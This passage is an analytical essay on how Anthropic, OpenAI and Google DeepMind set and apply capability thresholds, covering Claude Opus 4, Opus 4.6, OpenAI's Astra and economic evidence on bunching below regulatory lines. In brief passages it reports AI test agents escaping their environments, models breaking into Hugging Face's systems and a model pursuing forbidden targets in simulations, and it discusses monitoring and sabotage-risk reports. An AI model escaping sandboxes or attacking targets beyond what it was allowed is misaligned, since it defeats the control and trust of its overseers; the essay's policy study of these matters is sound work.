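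The policy still contains exact figures. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. Most of the figures now govern when the company reports and who can read the reports, whereas in 2023 they governed how to test a model.

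| Anthropic's policy | Line | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Named abilities, including autonomous replication | Tests specified in advance, a 6x buffer, a repeat every three months | Specific controls for each safety level |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Described abilities, such as automating an entry-level researcher's work | An affirmative case, due after a fourfold increase in Effective Compute or six months | Security and deployment standards defined by outcome |
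| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Described abilities with longer definitions | A risk assessment using tests that the company chooses | A company plan, plus a "strong argument" as the industry recommendation |

### Redrafting the line for AI research

While the rules on evidence became more open-ended, some of the thresholds became more detailed. The clearest case is the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has reworded repeatedly. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had two. A model crossed the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Version 3.0 had a single working test, which was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, with the pace of 2018 to 2024 as the baseline.

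Readers noticed that this definition could mean doubling either the progress of AI itself or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, in version 3.1, Anthropic chose the progress of AI. By version 3.4, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably involved automated research.

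The acceleration route requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. According to a footnote, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, "effective" scale grows ninefold. A year of doubled progress would fit two years' growth into one, so effective scale would grow about 81 times (9 × 9).

The normal rate has to be the higher of the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate that it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. The second figure can keep a model below the threshold even when AI has doubled the rate of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best sustained growth without AI was ninefold a year. Progress then becomes harder, and human researchers alone would now manage only threefold, but with AI doing much of the work, growth stays at ninefold.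 AI has doubled the rate of progress, since human researchers alone would need two years to achieve ninefold growth. The model still has not crossed the threshold, because ninefold a year is no faster than the old record.

Anthropic made this choice explicitly in July, reasoning that if progress is steady only because AI offsets a slowdown, it may well stay steady rather than accelerate. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is defensible if the danger is runaway acceleration, but less reassuring if the concern is how much of the research humans still understand, because that share could fall sharply while the pace of progress stayed the same.

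In May 2026, with version 3.3, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The February threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams of experts. The new one covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of the world's leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and there might be hundreds of these specialists. The required harm also changed, from damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold is still a standard, since someone has to judge whether a model can replace a specialist, but it leaves less room for disagreement than the February version.

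### OpenAI's scorecard and its replacement

In its beta framework of December 2023, OpenAI began with a scorecard that rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, both before and after safeguards. The company would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. These rules left no discretion once a model had been scored, but the scoring itself took judgment, because staff had to match test results and other evidence to written descriptions of each level.

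OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI's capability thresholds vary in precision. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat. A model can reach Critical in AI self-improvement by causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which has no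 numerical threshold.

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative" thresholds, scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level but do not establish that it has. OpenAI said it relied on automated tests because it now released models more often. Deeper investigations can then check what these tests found. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company, weighs the results and may want more evidence before it reaches a view. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the Board oversees those decisions.

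In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment" and contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this kind of disagreement systematically in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices*. They used affordance theory, which examines what an object makes possible for its users, to sort the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. They also compared the framework's coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. They concluded that the framework guarantees no particular mitigation, calls for evaluation of only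 a small minority of the catalogued risks, and allows the chief executive to release even very dangerous systems.

The finding about the chief executive follows directly from leadership's power to reject recommendations. The coverage finding is a weaker criticism, since OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms, not a general catalogue. The study is also a proof of concept on one document. Sorting verbs into categories also takes judgment, and the result describes what the text permits, which may be looser than what the company does.

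OpenAI's provision for Critical models looks the most like a fixed rule, but it also depends on the company's judgment. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt starts when OpenAI decides that a model is Critical, and it ends when OpenAI has written down safeguards that it considers good enough.

That provision became important in August 2026, when OpenAI, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra. News followed eleven days later that the framework itself would change. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and The Next Web, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), both reported a rewrite. OpenAI, in *Pacing model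 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), more mildly promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training, and to involve outside organizations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the model against the April 2025 thresholds, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement since.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

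Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, or CCLs, which are abilities that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company paired them with "early warning" evaluations, each with an alert threshold, a score set low enough that a model should reach it before the CCL, leaving time to respond before the next round of tests. The threshold serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer, but Google DeepMind can change it if progress speeds up and the margin begins to look too small.

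A fixed score therefore serves as a warning that people then interpret. The next version of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) builds on these evaluations with holistic assessments, which consider a model's capabilities as a whole and end in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another category, tracked capability levels, in certain domains.

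This combination works quite well because a low score is more conclusive than a high one. A low score on a good test can quickly clear most models, so the company needs to use judgment only for the few that reach the alert threshold. How much protection this gives depends on how high the threshold is, who may change it, and whether they may do so after seeing a score.

### From first test to sign-off

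A single determination shows how much the current texts leave to judgment. Suppose Anthropic has a new internal model that may have crossed the AI research threshold in version 3.4. Under Anthropic's procedures, the determination would go roughly as follows.

1. Someone decides that the model needs assessing. If the company determines that an internal model poses research-related risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days run from that determination, so the company controls when the clock starts. One fixed point limits this, because a model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research always counts as significant enough to cover in a Risk Report.

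2. Staff experts choose the evidence. They have to document their evaluations and results, but the policy names no test, no pass mark and no minimum effort at elicitation.

3. They compare the evidence with the line. On the acceleration route, they must choose a way to measure AI progress, estimate how fast it would have gone without AI, and judge whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling. The low bar of plausibility favours a finding that the model has crossed. They may also rely on what they expect as well as what they have observed. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold on that basis, according to the filing that Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

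4. Colleagues criticise the draft. In version 3.0 this was the task of "separate internal reviewers". In version 3.4 the authors "solicit" internal feedback and usually ask trusted outsiders as well, so they have more say over who criticises them.

5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and what follows for development and release. The officer also has the job of interpreting the policy where its meaning is unclear.

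6. They report the decision to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company. Both must approve in advance only if an argument about marginal risk, that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from everyone else's, played a "major role". The policy has no test for when a role is major.

7. If the model has crossed, an outside reviewer must examine the Risk Report, provided that the public version is "significantly redacted". The reviewer receives it within a week of the Board and has 30 days to comment, so the comments may arrive after the decision. A crossing requires a delay in only two situations, both of which turn on Anthropic's assessment of its competitors. In one, it has a clear lead and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the risk. In the other, its competitors all have strong safety measures and it has not matched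 them.

If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think the threshold is in the wrong place, they can also propose new wording, which the Board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July.

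## What developers decided when models reached the thresholds

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced four decisions about whether a model, or the company's research as a whole, had reached a capability threshold. In each case, the company could not tell for some time whether the threshold had been reached, and its decision depended largely on how it handled that uncertainty.

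### Claude Opus 4 and the biology threshold

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which it had not used before. The threshold in its policy was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

Some of the evidence came from a trial described in the Opus 4 system card, the report of test results that Anthropic published with the model. Novices spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer show the model to be below the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed it. It called the move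 to ASL-3 precautionary and provisional.

Anthropic had less choice in the decision than the word "precautionary" suggests. Under the policy in force, it had to treat a model as over the threshold if staff could not make a good case that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic still had to judge whether the case was good enough. Someone keen to avoid the extra safeguards could have argued that writing a plan is a long way from making a weapon, and nothing in the policy would have proved them wrong. Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted that the case was in doubt, the policy determined which level of safeguards applied.

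Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision, and the timing may be innocent, since nobody needs an exact definition of a standard until it is about to apply. Even so, the company was still changing its security requirements days before it had to meet them.

ASL-3 also required filters that block answers useful to a weapon-maker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in them from May 2025 to April 2026, and treats it as the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though the new rating was still "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on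 the blog ai.rud.is. Because a filter is either running or not, there was little to argue about once Anthropic noticed the gap. But noticing took eleven months, and a fixed requirement doesn't help much if nobody checks whether it is being met.

### Opus 4.6 and the junior researcher

Within a year, Anthropic faced a similar doubt under the same policy and handled it differently. The doubt concerned the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job. Anthropic had been able to rule out that a model had reached this threshold if the model failed software tasks lasting two to eight hours. But by the time of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026), its models were passing most of the automated tests, so it could no longer rely on low scores.

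Anthropic surveyed its own staff. None of the 18 heavy users surveyed about Opus 4.5 thought it could already do a junior researcher's whole job, and none of the 16 surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought better tools could get it there within three months. These people had used the models on real research, which gave them evidence that benchmarks can't provide. But they also worked for the company that a different answer would have burdened, and outsiders can't rerun their opinions as they could a test.

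On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend and explained how the company had reduced them.

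Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold but still wrote something close to the document that crossing it would have required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It had earlier written a pilot report on the models it had deployed as of summer 2025, to prepare for obligations that its policy might later impose, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Writing the report anyway is an easy way to deal with doubt about a threshold when crossing it only requires a document.

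The February 2026 decision is still hard to reconcile with the Opus 4 decision. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold and treated it as having crossed. In February 2026 it was unsure about the research threshold and concluded that the model was below it. Anthropic could reply that it had less doubt the second time, since it had measured an effect on novices in the biology case and its staff were unanimous in the research case. But the policy had no way to measure doubt, and it left the decision to the same two executives both times.

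METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It then reviewed the research section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This criticism of the argument does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect changes covered in an updated review.

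Two weeks after the February statement, Anthropic replaced its whole policy, and the new one had no threshold based on a junior researcher's job. The company never found that a model had crossed the old threshold.

### A threshold that the company met and its newest model did not

Anthropic now meets its research threshold if it has a model that could replace its research staff, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly driven in substantial part by automated research. Anthropic judged itself below this threshold in August 2026 and above it in November.

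In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

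METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The measurement of 1.97 is far too rough to settle whether the factor-of-two threshold was met. In a separate study, METR also estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which they convert into a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7. This does not put Anthropic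 below the threshold, because AI need only account for a substantial part of the doubling.

The result also depends on the comparison period. METR compared progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up during 2025 had causes other than AI, which could raise that baseline and make a doubling harder to reach. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) still concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

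Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The full evidence might not have settled it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the redacted material as open to several plausible interpretations.

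Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner traced how one paragraph changed across three versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- By 2 November, it had added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
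- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, judging from "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as over the line.

On 9 November, the day before the last of these, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In it, the company said it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

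Both findings can be true because they concern different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic is progressing at 1.8 times its baseline rate with Mythos 5.2 and expects to reach 2.3 times once it also uses the next models. Mythos 5.2 has not doubled the rate of progress and can't replace the research staff, but the company expects a doubling, and under the policy that expectation is enough.

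This capability threshold is odd because the company can cross it even when no model has. There is a good reason for this, since much of the evidence, as Anthropic told investors, comes from lagging indicators. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decision after the work that the decision should govern. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models.

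Anthropic used its judgment here to reach the stricter finding sooner, but the finding had little immediate effect. The company told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic's plan for this stage includes "eyes on everything", which means recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have acquired unintended goals, and internal testing that finds more holes in its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Most of these are goals that a company can meet to varying degrees. Anthropic has not committed to following its stronger industry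 recommendations on its own, so the finding did not by itself require it to delay a model.

### Astra and the halt

OpenAI's decision concerned a threshold with a much harsher consequence. When a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified Critical-standard safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

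On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group can respond to test results by finding that a model has crossed a threshold, finding that it has not, or asking for deeper research. The framework does not list being unable to rule out a crossing as a separate outcome, and unlike Anthropic's old policy, it does not count doubt as a crossing. It requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it lists the duty to halt only for models that have crossed.

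Without waiting for a firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. On 18 August OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold, and that many other jobs were waiting for stricter controls. It said the cost and delay to its research were great, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

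Some of the new controls were simple rules with a cautious default. When the monitoring system raises an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The framework had no such default for doubts about Astra as a whole.

That same day OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which, as Axios noted, dates from 2023. In April 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra arrived. The framework's appendix on safeguards and security described only what High models needed, so the rule to halt depended on a Critical standard that OpenAI had not yet written.

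On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It gave these findings:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
- It therefore built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
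- In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that took over the host computer when the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence, but the threshold requires "many" hardened critical systems, and the expert findings that OpenAI described came from one browser and one operating system. A company wanting to avoid the conclusion that its model had crossed the threshold could have argued that two systems are not "many". OpenAI instead weighed all the evidence together and decided that the model had crossed it. OpenAI did not name the body that made the decision. Its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which appoints the group's members and can decide without it. The Board can reverse leadership's decision.

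The consequence of designating Astra as Critical is harder to judge, because OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In simulations of the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, Sol went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI planned a general release with extra monitoring, but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and then to a programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company would not give a date and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

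Astra was therefore never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially inadequate. On a literal reading, the duty to halt began and ended on the same day. The actual pause came earlier, while OpenAI was still in doubt, and it was partial. The company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the designation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, although the framework's word is "halt".

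OpenAI can fairly defend what it did. It paused some work because it was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed, although its framework requires a halt only after a crossing, and it restarted the large training run only once its new security requirements were in place. But OpenAI also decided which work to stop and what would be enough to restart it, before it had published a Critical standard that anyone could compare with the result.

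Outside reactions to the August announcement were mostly favourable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought the slowdown might be the first by a leading lab over what its own AI could do, but noted that the company's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. Most of the security experts in Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, welcomed the pause. John Strand, who owns a security firm, did not think frontier companies could be trusted to police themselves.

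Nick Mo, who runs another security company, objected that freely downloadable models already had similar abilities, so limits on legitimate customers only made defence harder. The framework has a clause for roughly that situation, under which OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the same level without comparable protection. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, find that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

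### Which way the judgment went

The decisions differ in where they left room for judgment:

| Decision | Line | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Standard: significant help to a novice | Standard, with a rule that doubt counts as a crossing | Rule that ASL-3 applies, though much of ASL-3 is a standard |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Standard: a junior researcher's whole job | A fixed test until models passed it, then staff opinion | A written case, whose quality is a matter of judgment |
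| Anthropic's pace of research | A number, with a baseline that takes judgment | Standard: forecasts and the overall trend | Mostly company goals |
| OpenAI's Astra, cybersecurity | Standard: "many" hardened systems | Standard: benchmarks and expert attacks weighed together | A rule to halt on paper, a partial pause in practice |

The companies mostly used their judgment to be stricter when deciding whether they had reached a threshold, with the exception of Opus 4.6. They were more inclined to be lenient about what should follow. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it applied, and OpenAI replaced a halt with a slowdown.

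Companies may acknowledge that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences are manageable. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready for Opus 4, its November finding required little of it, and OpenAI made Astra's designation official only when it was satisfied with the safeguards. The Opus 4.6 decision fits this theory badly, because Anthropic found the model below the threshold even though a crossing would have required little more than a document it was writing anyway. With so few cases, the theory is worth keeping in mind but deserves little weight.

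By a rough estimate, fixed tests would have been stricter than the companies' judgment on Opus 4.6, more lenient on the pace of research, and about the same on Astra. If Anthropic had accepted only failure on the two-to-eight-hour tasks as proof that a model was below the research threshold, Opus 4.6 would have counted as over it. A strict cut-off at a factor of two, applied to METR's figure of 1.97, would have left the company below the threshold in August, and perhaps in November too. A pass mark on ExploitBench would have flagged Astra.

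These cases don't show how often judgment is wrong. Nobody knows whether Opus 4, without the filters, would have helped a novice build a weapon, so nobody can say whether Anthropic was prudent or wasted its money. The sample is also biased because it includes only decisions that companies chose to disclose. If a developer persuaded itself that its model had not crossed a threshold and told nobody, that case would be missing. Outsiders learned that Anthropic's July models may have crossed the research threshold only because the company let METR read the private report.

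## Bunching and creative compliance just below a fixed line

A fixed line would have shortened some of the arguments over Opus 4.6 and Astra, because a company that has passed a number has little left to dispute. But the company also knows the number in advance and can stop just short of it. Economists have measured this behavior in taxes, car design and bank size, and the same reasoning applies to the compute thresholds that the European Union, California and New York have put into law.

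### What a notch does

A notch is a jump in cost or duty at a single point on a scale. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes it from a kink, where only the rate of increase changes. An income tax has a kink at a given level if a higher rate applies only to income above that level. It has a notch if passing that level raises the rate on the person's whole income, so earning one more dollar can leave them poorer.

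Suppose crossing a compute line costs a developer F in evaluations, paperwork and delay, and each unit of compute above the line is worth v more than its price. A developer that stops at the line saves F but loses v for each unit it would otherwise have used above the line. Stopping is therefore better for any developer that would otherwise have exceeded the line by less than F/v.

As a hypothetical example, if compliance costs $10 million (F) and compute is worth $100 million per 10^25 FLOP (v), F/v is 10^24 FLOP. With a line at 10^25 FLOP, a developer that wanted to train with 1.08 × 10^25 would lose $8 million by staying under the line but save $10 million in compliance costs, so it would stay under. One that wanted 1.2 × 10^25 would lose $20 million by staying under, so it would cross.

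In practice the band is probably wider, because a developer's preferred size is roughly the point at which more compute stops paying for itself, so the last units are worth little. If the compute it gives up is worth $50 million per 10^25 FLOP on average, the band doubles to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Lawmakers have more control over F. If crossing the line only meant filing a report that cost $1 million, the original band would shrink to 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the line.

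### How economists measure it

Bunching is an excess of cases just on the less burdensome side of a notch. To measure it in one narrow slice of the scale, researchers take the number of cases observed, subtract the number expected without the notch, and divide the result by the expected number. If a slice contains 50 firms where 20 would be expected, the measure is 1.5. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) add up the excess over several slices and divide it by the average number expected per slice. They estimate the expected numbers by fitting a smooth curve to the data farther from the notch on both sides and extending it across the range in between.

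Kleven and Waseem used Pakistani tax returns for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. The schedule for self-employed people had thirteen notches. At 300,000 rupees, the rate on a person's whole income rose by 2.5 percentage points, so crossing that line cost about 7,500 rupees. Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching below the notches and fewer people than expected just above them. Almost 60 per cent of the self-employed reported income in even thousands, so the researchers also allowed for a preference for round numbers by looking at round numbers where the tax rate didn't change.

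Even so, many people stayed in the range of incomes just above a notch, where they could have worked less and kept more money. Between 50 and 80 per cent of the self-employed people in those ranges did so, as did about 90 per cent of wage earners. People who had filed before made this mistake less often, which suggests that many of the others did not understand the schedule. An AI developer with lawyers and a compute budget would presumably understand the threshold it faced.

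In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax schedule with kinks, which in effect removed their notches. Bunching at the old notches disappeared, and there was little or none at the new kinks.

### French firms, American cars and American banks

In the years around 2000, a French firm that reached 50 workers had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it dropped suddenly between 49 and 50 workers. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 workers were the same size a year later, compared with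 4 per cent of firms with 47 and 2 per cent of firms with 52. From the shape of the whole distribution, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

They also found that firms just below 50 workers were unusually productive for their size, because some would have grown without the threshold. If AI developers behave the same way, the models just below a compute line will be unusually capable for their size, and a regulator should not treat them as typical small models.

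Studies do not fully agree on how many of the French firms really stayed small. Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting was a major factor, since tax authorities and unions watch for it. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* compares the sizes that employers declared with sizes reconstructed from workers' social security records. The peak at 49 appears only in the declarations, and a large proportion of employers had manipulated the figure. However, Garicano and colleagues had seen a fainter drop in payroll data and got similar estimates from it. A compute threshold also depends on accurate counts, and developers count their own training compute.

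The evidence on cars is cleaner. The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as fuel economy falls, so a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500 and one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) counted the taxed models from 1991 to 2009 that were closest to a step. They found 150 with ratings ending in .5, just on the lower-tax side, and 99 ending in .4. If carmakers had not responded to the tax, there would have been about 124.5 on each side, so the lower-tax side had about 20 per cent more than expected. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Ratings of light trucks and of cars too efficient to owe the tax show no such pattern. Best-selling models were more likely to be on the lower-tax side, which makes sense if changing a design costs about the same however many cars the company sells.

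The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created or raised several regulatory thresholds based on a bank's total assets. As passed, it subjected banks above $10 billion to a new supervisor, a cap on the fees they charged shops for debit card payments, and annual stress tests. New York Fed economists, in Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), counted banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in each quarter. The share below $10 billion rose from 48 per cent before the Act to 77 per cent after it, with no similar shift among slightly smaller or larger banks. Banks just under $10 billion also became about half as likely to cross the line and stay over it for the following year (25 of 167 before, 16 of 217 after).

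Congress and the regulators later replaced the single category for banks above $50 billion with four categories, so that the rules would tighten in smaller steps. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that bunching below $50 billion fell after this 2019 reform, but that banks began to bunch below two of the new lines, at $100 billion and $250 billion, apparently because even the smaller steps were expensive enough to be worth avoiding.

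Bunching may sometimes be useful. The New York Fed economists point out that very large banks can endanger the financial system, so a rule that makes banks reluctant to grow might do some good. That defence works when the measured quantity is itself the danger, but compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a model trained with 5 per cent less of it is hardly any safer.

### Obeying the letter

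Bunching is lawful, and it is honest in the sense that the car really burns less fuel. Creative compliance means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The term is associated with Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law who studied how companies avoid tax and make their accounts look better.

Among other practices, McBarnet examined how companies kept debt off the balance sheet. Before 1989, British law defined a subsidiary mainly by who owned its shares and controlled its board. A company could therefore set up a business that it controlled in practice but that fell outside the definition, and leave that business's debts out of the group's accounts. Parliament responded with a broader test of actual control. McBarnet's work suggests that each precise definition gives advisers something new to design around. Broad principles are harder to get round, but also harder for officials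 to enforce.

Sallee and Slemrod describe two kinds of vehicle designed to do the job of a car without being taxed as one. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers put windows in the panels and upholstered seats in the back. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, three-wheeled motorcycles with long benches for up to eight passengers soon appeared.

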